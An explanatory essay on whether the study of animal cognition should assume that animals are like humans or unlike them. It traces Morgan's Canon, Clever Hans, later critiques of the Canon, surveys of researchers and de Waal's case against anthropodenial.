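# Should the study of animal minds assume similarity to humans or difference from them?

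## The question and where it came from

Comparative cognition is the study of how different animals perceive, learn, remember and solve problems. Researchers cannot observe an animal's thoughts, so they infer them from behaviour. Often the same behaviour fits both the hypothesis that the animal has a capacity much like a human one and the hypothesis that it does not. Researchers have argued for more than a century about which hypothesis, if either, should be the default assumption, meaning the one that stands until evidence overturns it. The stock example is Tony, a fox terrier that belonged to the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936). Tony let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of the garden gate with his head.

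A passer-by who saw Tony put his head under the latch, lift it, wait for the gate to swing open and leave might naturally suppose that he understood what he was doing. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015), Morgan wrote out the thoughts an observer might credit to the dog: the gate stays shut because the latch holds it, so lifting the latch will open it. The rival account is that Tony learned by trial and error. He once lifted the latch by accident, found the gate open, and came to repeat what had worked without understanding how the latch held the gate. Both accounts predict the same performance, so someone who has seen only the finished trick can't tell which is right.

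Morgan had watched Tony learn the trick. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he recounted how the young dog ran up and down a low wall beside the gate, pushing his head out between the railings in one place after another to look at the road. After three or four minutes Tony happened to put his head out beneath the latch. He pulled back and began looking out elsewhere before he noticed the gate swinging open and bolted. From then on Morgan waited for Tony to open the gate himself. It took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before the dog went straight to the right spot. In a later book, *The Animal Mind*, Morgan added that even with biscuits he could not teach Tony to lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head.

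This history favours trial and error, since a dog that understood the latch should have stopped searching the other railings sooner. But it comes from one observer watching one dog, and it doesn't rule out that Tony came to understand something after the accident. Morgan himself became more careful about the case, and later thought that Tony did have the goal of getting out into the road but had not at first discovered how to do it.

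Often nobody has watched the animal learn the behaviour in question. Morgan discussed a dog that chased a rabbit nearly every morning along a curved shrubbery and always lost it down a drain at the far end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit there. Andrew Wilson, who reported the case, thought the dog had concluded that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought the sight of the rabbit had simply brought the drain to mind. The philosopher L. T. Hobhouse objected that the dog wanted the rabbit, not the drain, so it must have expected the rabbit to be at the drain shortly, which is already a kind of judgement. Morgan answered that this was all he had meant. By then the two men agreed on what the dog did and very nearly on what went on in its head, and their remaining disagreement was largely about words. But Morgan had no record of the dog's learning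 to use against Wilson's reading, so he relied on the rule now called Morgan's Canon, which tells the interpreter not to invoke a higher mental faculty where a lower one will do.

### The terms of the dispute

The lower process in these arguments is usually associative learning, in which links between events, or between actions and their outcomes, grow stronger or weaker with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes two common forms. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to one event because it has regularly accompanied another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the taste of food without any training, and they came to salivate at the sound of a bell alone after often hearing it before meals. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action change how often the animal performs it. A cat shut in a puzzle box tries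 many movements until one happens to open the door, and over repeated trials it makes that movement more often and the others less.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike built the puzzle box, a small slatted cage in which he put hungry cats with food in view outside. In most versions the cat had to pull a loop of cord, press a lever or stand on a platform to get out. In others, as Morgan reported, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. The cats learned this too, and in time the lick shrank to a trace of the full movement. Licking has no mechanical connection with a door, so the cats could not have learned it by understanding how the door worked. An animal's success at opening something is therefore weak evidence that it knows how the thing opens.

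Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to animals, and the word usually implies that doing so is unjustified. The opposite mistake, denying animals a trait they share with humans, had no established name until recently. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, call it anthropectomy, from the Greek for "human" and "cutting out", and the primatologist Frans de Waal calls it anthropodenial. Writers use these words loosely. Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, points out that "anthropomorphism" may mean a false claim about an animal, a tendency to make such claims, or a research method that starts from the human case. Calling a hypothesis anthropomorphic in the last sense is not evidence that it is false.

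Anthropocentrism is the separate tendency to treat humans as special, or as the standard for measuring other minds. It can lead to either mistake. Someone who takes the human mind as the model may see human-like minds in animals that lack them, or may overlook an animal's abilities because they differ in form from human ones.

### What a default is for

A default assumption can do at least three jobs, and much of the later disagreement comes from running them together.

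The default assumption may only settle which hypothesis a researcher tests first. For this purpose it has to be fruitful, and whether it is probable matters much less. Dewey's example is a primatologist who sees one rhesus monkey "smile" at another. She starts with the human explanation, that the monkey is showing happiness. Then she notices that the smiling monkey immediately retreats, which a happy monkey would hardly do, and she adopts the explanation ethologists now accept, that the expression signals submission. Her first guess was wrong but did little harm, because she kept checking. She could equally have started from an association between the grin and the other monkey's reaction.

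A default may also settle what to conclude when the data don't favour either hypothesis. Suppose Tony's owner had never looked out of the window. One psychologist would report that the dog did not understand the latch, another that he did, and a third that nobody knew. In *Not Null Enough*, Bausman and Halina (2018) describe how comparative psychologists commonly label one hypothesis the "null" because it is simple, and accept it until something refutes it. They argue that this practice is unjustified. Whether or not they are right, a default used this way determines what people believe about animals, so it seems to need some reason to think the favoured account is more likely to be true.

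The question also arises in the treatment of animals, where people such as zookeepers have to act before the science is finished. Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018), in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, credit better enclosures to people who imagined how they themselves would respond to captivity and added companions, toys and other stimulation, after which listlessness and other abnormal behaviour greatly diminished. In these decisions, how much harm a mistake would do matters as well as how likely it is. Keeping apes in a bare cage seriously wrongs them if they get bored, which is worse than wasting some toys on apes that don't.

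A researcher can take a different position in each of these roles without being inconsistent. She might test association first, withhold judgement when the results are unclear, and still furnish the cage as a precaution. Problems start when an argument suited to one role is used to support another. Association is easier to test, which is a reason to test it early but isn't evidence that it is the right explanation. Similarly, the risk of cruelty justifies treating an ape with care but isn't evidence about what the ape is thinking.

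### From Darwin to Morgan

The modern argument began with evolution. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, "great as it is", is "one of degree and not of kind". To show how large the gap was, he imagined an ape admitting that it could crack nuts with a stone but had never thought of shaping a stone into a tool, and that it could not follow metaphysical reasoning or solve a mathematical problem. But he claimed that love, memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all occur in other animals, at least in an early form. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich write in *Building a science of animal minds* that people at the time thought the theory of evolution predicted this continuity of mind, which gave Darwin's followers a motive to document it.

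George Romanes, Darwin's protégé, collected reports from books, journals and a large number of correspondents. He knew this material was weak. In *Animal Intelligence*, first published in 1882, he explained that he had meant to use only observers known to be competent, but found that most of the striking cases came from unknown people. So he adopted three filters. He rejected anonymous reports. If the observer was unknown, he considered whether the circumstances left much room for faulty observation. He also looked for similar reports from independent witnesses.

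Romanes's chapter on cats shows the kind of evidence he accepted. A correspondent's housekeeper saw a cat whose milk had dried up carrying a piece of bread to her kittens, and Romanes thought the cat's reasoning "obvious". Another correspondent reported a cat that scattered crumbs on the grass to attract birds. Romanes admitted that this bordered on the incredible, but he kept it because of two related stories. One cat had learned to lie in wait where people threw crumbs, and another had scratched snow off buried crumbs and laid them out on top. He treated the three ways of using crumbs as increasing levels of intelligence.

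The filters test whether an event took place, not what the animal was thinking. A dozen honest witnesses to the bread incident would tell us no more about the animal's thoughts than one would. Morgan's complaint was close to this. In an 1886 article that Fitzpatrick and Goodrich discuss, he examined Romanes's report of an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope to reach a key. The witness had written that the animal recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". The report did not separate the fact that the animal untied the knots from the inference that it recognised the obstacle.

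At that stage Morgan doubted that a science of animal minds was possible. He argued that people could understand other minds only by analogy with their own, and that animals could not tell them when they were wrong. He compared the task to doing astronomy with mirrors of unknown curvature. By 1894, when he published the *Introduction*, he had changed his mind and was promoting experiments, especially on how a behaviour develops. In one experiment with Tony, he threw a ball so that it bounced off the left side of a corner until the dog had learned to cut across and meet it. Then he sent it to the right. Tony ran to the left as before and searched for eleven minutes without finding it. A dog that understood rebounds would have adjusted, while one that had merely learned a successful route would have run left, as Tony did. Because the two explanations predicted different behaviour, Morgan could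 choose between them without a default assumption about animal minds.

### Clever Hans

The case of a horse named Hans did the most to discredit generous interpretations of animal behavior. In 1904 his owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, gave free daily shows in Berlin at which Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, Hans tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled out words from a table of letters and named musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away. Educators put him at the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. In September a group of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, found no sign of deliberate trickery, and many people took this to mean that the horse could think.

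Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, which he reported in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans read numbers from cards, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if not. For sums, two people each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that only the horse could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result.

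So Hans was getting information from the people around him. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. When the questioner finished speaking, he leaned very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten and others who got good answers from the horse made these movements without knowing it. Pfungst could produce any answer he liked by making the movements on purpose, and could make Hans fail by holding them back.

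The story is usually told as a warning against anthropomorphism, and rightly. Von Osten explained the failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, and lost respect for him. He held his assumption so firmly that no result could have counted against the horse. But most of the sceptics had alleged deliberate signalling, and they were probably wrong too. Stumpf admitted that he had not expected the cue to be a movement, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager missed. He had underrated the animal's eyesight. Pfungst settled the matter with a test, having decided beforehand that Hans could think if he answered correctly when nobody else knew the answer, and depended on signals if he failed. Pfungst's further verdict that Hans was "quite unable to count" goes a little beyond this result, since a horse that could earn carrots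 by watching people's heads had no need to count.

### Behaviourism and the return of the mind

Over the following decades many psychologists, especially in the United States, stopped studying animal minds. Behaviourism, which John B. Watson launched in 1913, confined psychology to observable behaviour and the conditions that produce it. Its historians often counted Morgan as a forerunner, partly because his work helped inspire Thorndike's experiments. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich reject this view of Morgan. The mature Morgan wanted to find out what went on in animals' minds, a question behaviourists wanted to drop. Anthropomorphism came to be treated almost as professional misconduct, and Bruni and colleagues quote one author who called it a "cardinal crime".

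Mental explanations of animal behavior began to return in the 1970s. In 1976 the zoologist Donald Griffin urged biologists in *The Question of Animal Awareness* to study animals' thoughts and experiences again, and the field that grew from this aim became known as cognitive ethology. Experimenters also began to credit animals with specific kinds of memory and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from 1998 on western scrub jays, which hide food in many places. The jays remembered what they had hidden, where and when, and did not go back for worms that had been in the ground long enough to spoil. Researchers called this "episodic-like" memory, meaning that it resembles human recollection of past events but is not necessarily the same.

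Morgan's problem at the gate also recurred. Dewey describes young male primates that avoid the gaze of dominant males while mating. The young males may have learned to associate that gaze with a beating, or they may know that a dominant male who sees them will attack. Both explanations fit what observers have recorded, and it is very hard to design an observation that would fit only one.

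## The case for assuming difference: Morgan's Canon

A learned fear of a dominant male's gaze would explain the young primates' behaviour just as well as knowledge of what he can see would. Researchers who favour the first explanation in cases like this usually cite Morgan's Canon. In 1894 Morgan wrote that we may never attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". The Canon is the best-known form of the difference default, the rule that we should assume an animal lacks a human-like capacity until someone shows otherwise.

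When Morgan restated the rule a few pages later, he required that the lower interpretation be one we can "fairly" make. The word matters because an ingenious critic can think up a lower explanation for almost anything.

Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, compared four editions of the book and found that Morgan added one paragraph to this passage after the first edition. In it, Morgan proposed replacing "faculty" with "psychological processes", because "faculty" might suggest a mind made of separate compartments. He also added a rider that the Canon "by no means excludes" an explanation by higher processes if we already have "independent evidence" that they occur in the animal under observation. If other experiments had shown that these same young males keep track of what their rivals can see, the Canon would allow us to suppose that they use this knowledge while mating. But the evidence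 has to come from the animal in question, so the rider, strictly read, gives no weight to the presence of the ability in a related species, such as our own.

Morgan meant the Canon as a rule for science only. He granted that farmers, kennel keepers and horse breakers get on perfectly well by treating animals' minds as much like their own. He answered the complaint that the Canon is ungenerous to animals by saying that anyone who makes it is assuming the animal has the higher faculty, which is the point at issue. He added that interpreting an animal's faculties meanly hardly has the practical consequences of interpreting a neighbour's conduct meanly, which can do the neighbour grave wrong. This second reply is poor, since how people house and handle animals depends partly on what they think animals can feel, but the first reply is unaffected.

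### What Morgan meant by it

Psychologists have usually taken the Canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the explanation with the fewest assumptions, but Morgan had already rejected simplicity as a defence of it. He agreed that it often seems simpler to explain a clever action by reasoning than by long practical experience, but he answered that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. Direct creation is a simpler account of living things than evolution, and a sudden crack in the earth is a simpler account of the Colorado canyon than ages of erosion by a river, yet scientists accept the more complicated account in both cases. He also pointed out that an explanation by reasoning is simple only if we have already assumed that the animal has a complex mind, and that assumption needs its own evidence. It is also disputed whether explanations by association are in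 fact simpler.

Thomas holds the historian E. G. Boring largely responsible for the confusion. Boring's *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929) linked the Canon to Ockham's razor and presented Morgan's early work as a reaction against Romanes's anecdotes and anthropomorphism. Thomas rejects both claims. He argues that Morgan had in mind a hierarchy of mental processes produced by natural selection. On this reading, if we know that an animal has a lower process but don't know that it has a higher one, we should explain its behaviour by the one we know it has.

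Thomas points out that Morgan regarded Romanes as a friend and publicly praised his work after he died. This evidence is weaker than Thomas suggests, because Morgan had objected in 1886 to the reports Romanes relied on, and people can admire a friend while disagreeing with his methods. Thomas's argument about anthropomorphism is stronger, because Morgan still held in the *Introduction* that people can interpret other minds only by analogy with their own.

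Morgan explained the difficulty by imagining an intelligent chronometer that studies other timepieces. It knows only its own works, so it would explain every clock by a mainspring and a balance wheel. If it could open them, it would find that it was right about other chronometers and roughly right about cheaper watches. But a kitchen clock runs on weights and a pendulum, so the chronometer should refrain from explaining it by its own works. Morgan, who himself used the human mind to interpret animal minds, set limits to that method by comparing other vertebrates to the cheaper watches and insects to the kitchen clock.

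The historian Gregory Radick gives a different account of the Canon's origin. As Fitzpatrick and Goodrich summarise it, Morgan was codifying his existing belief that higher thought requires language. The entry on the Canon in the online encyclopedia OECS traces this belief to the philologist Max Müller, and adds that Morgan turned to an evolutionary defence after research on animal communication had challenged Müller's position. If Radick is right, the Canon began as the conclusion that animals can't reason because they can't talk, and only later became a rule of method. That conclusion would be a poor basis for a rule meant to help find out whether animals reason.

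Fitzpatrick and Goodrich think the Canon makes sense only as part of the experimental programme that Morgan took up in the early 1890s. They credit much of Morgan's turn to experiment, and its focus on how behaviour develops, to his correspondence with the little-known T. Mann Jones. On their reading, the Canon belongs with experiments like those on Tony, where watching a habit form can show which process produced it.

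Morgan nevertheless relied heavily on the Canon. At the end of the *Introduction*, in a passage Thomas reprints, he concluded that the evidence did not justify the hypothesis that any animal is even "incipiently rational". He then admitted that if someone found good reason to reject the Canon, his whole argument would "fall to the ground". His own reason for accepting it therefore deserves scrutiny.

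### Morgan's argument from evolution

Morgan described three ways to gauge how far an animal's mind has evolved, using the human mind as the only available measure. On the "method of levels", a dog has the lowest human faculties in full, falls somewhat short in the middle ones and lacks the highest. On the "method of uniform reduction", it has every human faculty, all reduced in the same proportion. On the "method of variation", each faculty can vary independently, so a dog might surpass humans in one and lack another. Morgan thought variation the most probable, because natural selection should develop whichever faculties are useful in an animal's way of life. He also thought it the hardest to apply, because it is the least anthropomorphic.

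An evolutionist might object that no faculty comes from nothing, so simpler animals must have at least a rudimentary form of reason. Morgan answered that this follows only if higher faculties cannot evolve out of lower ones. If they can, some animals may be at a stage before the higher faculty appeared. He concluded that we are "logically bound not to assume the existence of these higher faculties" until someone shows good reason to believe they exist.

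As it stands, this is too quick. An animal that may lack reason may also have it, and the mere possibility of absence is a poor ground for assuming absence. Philosophers have generally thought the argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree. They find a better argument in two of Morgan's assumptions: an organism with a higher mental faculty must also have a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage. Combined with the rest of Morgan's chapter, these assumptions yield an argument along the following lines:

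1. Any animal that has the higher faculty also has the lower one, because the higher evolved out of the lower.
2. A new faculty evolves only if it brings an advantage that the animal did not have before.
3. If the lower faculty is enough to produce some useful behaviour, animals with only the lower faculty already enjoy the benefit of that behaviour.
4. So the benefit of that behaviour cannot explain why the higher faculty would have evolved.
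5. So the behaviour gives us no reason to credit the animal with the higher faculty, while the lower one is there in any case.

The dog in the example ran straight to the drain and caught its rabbit. If the sight of a rabbit brings the drain to mind, and this is enough for the dog to catch the rabbit, then understanding chords and arcs would not help it do so. In that case, catching rabbits at drains can't be the reason dogs would have evolved a grasp of geometry.

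The argument supplies the asymmetry between the two faculties that Morgan's own conclusion lacked, because the dog has the lower one whichever hypothesis is true. It also explains why the rider belongs with the rule. If dogs did something useful that association could not produce, selection could have favoured the higher faculty for that purpose, and a dog might then use it on rabbits too.

But the conclusion is only that the behaviour isn't evidence for the higher faculty. Dogs might still have evolved some geometrical sense for another task and never shown it at the drain. To conclude that the faculty is absent, we would need to know that nothing else in the dog's life requires it, and we can't learn that from one incident.

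The second premise is the weakest. Some traits spread by chance or because they are linked to a useful trait. And even if every new faculty brings an advantage, the advantage need not be a new behaviour. Tony took nearly three weeks to master the latch. A dog that understood latches might have managed it in a day, and when food is at stake, that difference could affect survival. So selection can favour a higher faculty that produces an old behaviour faster or with fewer mistakes. Step 4 leaves out this possibility because it treats any behaviour the lower faculty *can* produce as one it produces as well as the higher faculty would.

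The first premise is safer, at least when the lower process is association, which humans have certainly kept. But it isn't guaranteed, because a lower faculty can shrink under the method of variation, and Morgan gave no reason why it could never shrink to nothing. Clatterbuck and Sober say their main goal is to show where the argument fits in Morgan's thinking, not to defend it or the Canon.

### Four rules under one name

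The Canon is hard to judge partly because people who cite it follow different rules. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes four, which he calls prohibitive, conservative, restraining and cautionary. An imaginary experiment shows how they differ.

A monkey earns food by judging whether a panel of dots is dense or sparse. It can also press a third key to skip the trial for a smaller but certain reward, and it does so mainly when the panel is close to the borderline. The monkey may know that it is unsure, which would be metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states. Or it may have learned that borderline panels earn it less food. These results fit both explanations. In a second experiment, the monkey gets no feedback until the session is over, so it can't learn which panels earn less, and it still skips the difficult ones.

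| Version of the Canon | Verdict after the first experiment | Verdict after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Explain the key presses by panels and rewards. No explanation by mental states is acceptable. | The same. |
| Conservative | Conclude, for now, that the monkey learned which panels pay badly and that metacognition is absent. | Drop the payoff account, but adopt any other lower explanation that fits before turning to metacognition. |
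| Restraining | Don't accept metacognition. There is no need to accept the payoff account either. | Accept metacognition if no lower explanation remains. |
| Cautionary | No verdict. Remember Clever Hans and look for lower explanations. | No verdict. Keep looking for possible mistakes. |

The prohibitive version was common among behaviourists, and Fitzpatrick names Clive Wynne as perhaps its most prominent recent defender. It is the hardest version to justify, and it contradicts Morgan's rider. Rejecting a mental explanation because it is anthropomorphic assumes that only humans have the mental process in question, when the research is supposed to find out whether that is true. The fact that thoughts are unobservable does not justify the prohibition either. Physicists accept Higgs bosons because of their effects, and Fitzpatrick argues that psychologists can define a kind of memory in the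 same way, by what it enables an animal to do.

Most explicit statements of the Canon today are conservative. Fitzpatrick quotes Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall, who wrote in 2006 that without clear evidence of a more complex process "we must then conclude that a simpler learning process" is enough. He objects that a researcher who follows this advice accepts the lower explanation even though the data don't favour it. Researchers usually adopt the Canon because they fear crediting animals with too much, but a researcher who stays neutral avoids that mistake just as well, without the risk of crediting them with too little. Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair denialism" to conclude that an animal lacks an ability merely because one can construct a lower explanation.

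Fitzpatrick also thinks the conservative rule would have held back discoveries. Karl von Frisch worked for decades before he could establish that honeybees dance to tell one another where to find food. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees simply followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted the scent explanation at the outset. This is a guess about one man's motivation, and the rule wouldn't have stopped him, since a scientist can spend years testing a hypothesis she doesn't yet accept. The objection is stronger when applied to a whole field, where a default may influence which projects seem worth years of work.

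Fitzpatrick believes that many people who state the conservative rule actually follow the restraining one. Morgan also wavered between the two, sometimes using the Canon to defend a lower explanation and sometimes only to avoid accepting a higher one. The argument from Clatterbuck and Sober's two assumptions supports the restraining version better, since it gives us a reason not to infer the higher faculty without establishing whether the animal has it.

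An experiment on rats shows how useful the restraining version can be. Thomas and L. M. Noble trained rats to pick the odd item out of a set. A rat that does well may have the concept of oddity. But it may instead have formed a learning set, meaning that practice on many similar problems has taught it to solve new ones quickly, so overall success doesn't prove that it has the concept. Thomas explains that the two accounts differ on the first trial with new items. A rat with the concept should beat chance on that trial, while a rat with a learning set needs the trial to find out which item is rewarded and should beat chance from the second. Thomas and Noble concluded that they had good evidence for a learning set but not for the concept.

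In *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, M. R. Karin-D'Arcy defends the Canon against colleagues who consider it obsolete. She argues that it "forces one to dig deeper when designing experiments". Fitzpatrick, who quotes this passage, replies that researchers should dig just as deep before they accept an explanation in terms of lower psychological processes. For much of the twentieth century, he says, psychologists assumed, without direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. He would replace the Canon with evidentialism, which favours no explanation in advance.

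The restraining rule also becomes unreasonable if a researcher must rule out every possible lower explanation before accepting a higher one, because scientists can almost never rule out every alternative to a hypothesis. Morgan's word "fairly" partly guards against this by letting a researcher dismiss lower explanations that are merely conceivable.

The cautionary version of Morgan's Canon is a warning for students and doesn't help interpret any particular result. Fitzpatrick accepts the warning but objects that teachers tell students about Clever Hans and have no matching stories about researchers who wrongly denied an animal an ability.

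### Are higher abilities rare?

The conservative version needs some reason to think that the lower explanation is more likely to be true when both fit the data. The strongest modern argument appeals to how common each kind of process is. Sara Shettleworth, as Fitzpatrick reports her view, notes that habituation (the fading of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence) and classical conditioning are already known to be widespread among animals. More sophisticated processes are probably much rarer. Peter Carruthers argues similarly that metacognition is extremely demanding and requires an animal to have first-order thought already, meaning thought about the world rather than its own mental states. So before looking at the behaviour, we should expect a given animal to lack metacognition.

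Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that all the species under study can learn by association and that one in ten also has metacognition. For a species picked at random, the odds are 9 to 1 against metacognition. The monkey's first results were equally likely on either hypothesis, so they don't change the odds. Suppose the second results were five times as likely if the monkey has metacognition. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the odds in its favour by five, which gives 9 to 5 against. Metacognition is still less likely than not, at about 36%, even though the evidence clearly favours it.

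If the argument works, it gives the conservative Canon the support it lacked. It makes the lower explanation more probable even when the experiment doesn't favor either explanation, and it supports the conclusion that the ability is absent, which Morgan's argument did not. But the argument depends on the figure of one in ten, and we would need some way to know that figure.

Carruthers's first consideration, that metacognition requires first-order thought, gives less support than it seems to. It implies that metacognition can't be more common than first-order thought, but metacognition could be nearly as common. If nine tenths of the species with first-order thought also had metacognition, the requirement would still hold, and a species with first-order thought would probably have metacognition too. The second consideration, that metacognition is demanding, is a better reason to expect it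 to be rare. But Fitzpatrick says that research on metacognition is too young to show how widespread it is, and that it might be common because it is so useful.

Shettleworth's argument seems stronger, because psychologists have found associative learning in so many species. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich, who published on this in 2014 under the name Meketa, objects that the rule itself may have made association look so widespread. Suppose that a hundred species each solve a problem, and that either association or some higher process could explain each success. Researchers who follow the conservative Canon record a hundred cases of association, even though none of the results favoured it over the higher process. Someone then cites these cases to show that association is everywhere, and uses this to justify the same verdict on the next species.

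Fitzpatrick makes a similar point using the work of Randy Gallistel, who argues that traditional association models fail to explain even the standard conditioning experiments, and that much richer information-processing models do better. Fitzpatrick thinks few researchers noticed the problem because association was the default and nobody had to defend it.

A defender can answer that much of the evidence for associative learning doesn't depend on the Canon. The link between licking and the door opening was arbitrary, so Thorndike's cats had nothing to understand about it, and their success is good evidence that consequences alone can shape what a cat does. Experimenters can run similar tests on other species. According to OECS, associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and in several invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. To the extent that this list rests on such tests,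 it isn't circular. Gallistel's argument doesn't shorten the list, because it concerns the mechanism behind this learning and not how many animals are capable of it. But the argument does raise a different difficulty, because if the mechanism is sophisticated, calling it "lower" is harder to defend.

This answer shows that lower processes are common, but the conservative Canon also requires higher ones to be rare. An animal that can learn by association may have other abilities too, so we can infer little from a long list of associative learners about how many also have metacognition. To show that metacognition is rare, we would need to find species that fail well-designed tests of it, and failures are hard to interpret because an animal may be frightened, bored or confused by the apparatus. If researchers instead assume that the ability is absent wherever nobody has demonstrated it, Mikhalevich's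 objection applies in full.

A presumption of difference survives, but its strength should vary with the species and the ability. Fitzpatrick agrees that metacognition is probably too much for the tiny brain of a fruit fly, but he thinks Carruthers's argument loses its force for the primates closest to us, because humans certainly have metacognition. How much relatedness should raise the odds is disputed, but the effect could be large. If we began at even odds for a chimpanzee, the results that left the monkey at 9 to 5 against would put the chimpanzee at 5 to 1 in favour. OECS describes a reasonable use of the Canon that fits this varying presumption and is much more limited than Morgan's "in no case" rule. Where researchers know that a species has some basic form of learning, they should rule it out as an explanation before inferring anything more sophisticated.

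### What researchers think of the Canon

Most scientists in the field approve of the Canon, at least when asked about it in general terms. In January 2021, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton surveyed researchers who had recently published in six journals of animal cognition and comparative psychology (*The hidden side of animal cognition research*, 2021). They received 210 completed replies, a response rate of 21.6%. The respondents had a median of 14 years in the field and 17 papers. Of these respondents, 38.6% agreed somewhat and 31.9% agreed strongly that the Canon is important to use when interpreting results.

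Nearly four fifths of those who received the survey didn't complete it, and people with strong views on method may have been more likely to take part. A bigger problem is that one question can't distinguish between Fitzpatrick's four versions. Respondents read the Canon in its later wording, with "processes" and "fairly", but without the rider. A scientist who assumes that animals lack metacognition until someone proves otherwise could agree with it, and so could one who only wants students to remember Clever Hans.

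The written comments suggest that respondents did have different rules in mind. Farrar and colleagues counted 30 comments that stressed parsimony and 16 that criticised or qualified the Canon. One respondent compared the Canon to Occam's razor and said that researchers who propose a more complicated explanation must demonstrate it. Another wrote that the Canon "often leads to more bias rather than less" and preferred to look at a species' place on the evolutionary tree. A third doubted that anyone could apply it well without unbiased knowledge of which processes count as lower.

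In a later survey, *Morgan’s canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues asked more than 200 comparative psychologists about the Canon, parsimony and the contrast between associative and cognitive explanations. OECS describes the study as qualitative and cites it for the finding that the parsimony reading now dominates, although Morgan himself denied that the Canon was about parsimony. It also reports that practitioners' views differ in places from what the published literature claims about them. In particular, they don't seem to think the Canon draws a line between association and cognition.

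*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an article published alongside the survey, says the results show that researchers still value the Canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past. That comparison is uncertain. The article calls the survey a first empirical look at what the Canon means to the scientists who use it, so there is no similar earlier survey to compare it with. Older researchers may have been more flexible in the laboratory than their textbooks suggest.

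The finding about association matters more for the argument because the case from rarity rests largely on how widespread associative learning is, and so supports a rule that ranks association below other processes. If practitioners don't understand the Canon that way, they need some other account of what makes a process "lower". Thomas thinks researchers can agree on a few comparisons, such as between rote association and concept learning, and should follow the spirit of the Canon in those cases. But he holds that the rule as Morgan strictly intended it will be useless until psychologists accept a common hierarchy of mental processes. Several, including Thomas, had proposed one, but none had won general acceptance when he wrote.

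## The case for assuming similarity: evolutionary continuity

The similarity default is the rule that we should assume an animal, especially a close relative of humans, shares a human capacity until someone shows that it doesn't. The rule is based on kinship rather than on a ranking of mental processes. Its best-known defender is Frans de Waal, who studied chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia.

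*Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) discusses Binti Jua, a gorilla who had become famous the summer before. After a three-year-old boy fell 20 feet into the primate exhibit at Chicago's Brookfield Zoo, she scooped him up, sat on a log with him in her lap, patted his back and carried him to one of the exhibit's doorways. Politicians praised her compassion. Some scientists pointed out that people had reared her and had used a stuffed animal to teach her how to mother, and suggested that her maternal instinct had misfired.

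De Waal thought this unlikely, because Binti had her own 17-month-old infant on her back and could hardly have mistaken a blond boy in sneakers and a red T-shirt for a young gorilla. He also saw a double standard. When someone rescues a dog hit by a car, nobody explains the kindness away by asking whether the rescuer grew up around a kennel. And Binti's behaviour fitted other reports of apes. Chimpanzees put an arm around the victim of an attack, and bonobos lead newcomers by the hand through the corridors of their building.

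People who doubt that apes feel sympathy often appeal to parsimony, arguing that sympathy is too much to assume. De Waal replied that parsimony also counts against assuming a huge mental gap between species that separated so recently. If two closely related species act in the same way, he wrote, "their underlying mental processes are probably the same, too". The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived 6 to 8 million years ago, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose this ancestor already comforted others. If humans and chimpanzees now do so for quite different reasons, at least one lineage has replaced the cause of the behaviour while keeping the behaviour. If both do it for the same reason, no such replacement took place. On this view, the sceptic is making the larger assumption and must justify it. The argument does not establish that an account with fewer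 evolutionary changes is more probable.

Binti's sceptics did cite her training as a reason, though, and one gorilla's training would matter even if gorillas in general feel sympathy. The double standard is also not entirely arbitrary, because we can ask the person who rescued the dog why he did it. De Waal himself said he did not know what went through Binti's head.

### The charge of anthropodenial

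De Waal uses "anthropodenial" to mean blindness both to what is human-like in animals and to what is animal-like in humans. He wanted to show that a scientist who avoids human terms can still be mistaken. Georgia, a chimpanzee at Yerkes, liked to fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming. She mingled with the other chimpanzees, waited for minutes with her lips closed if necessary, and sprayed the visitors once they were close. When de Waal caught her preparing to do this, he looked her in the eye, pointed and told her in Dutch that he had seen her. She stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest.

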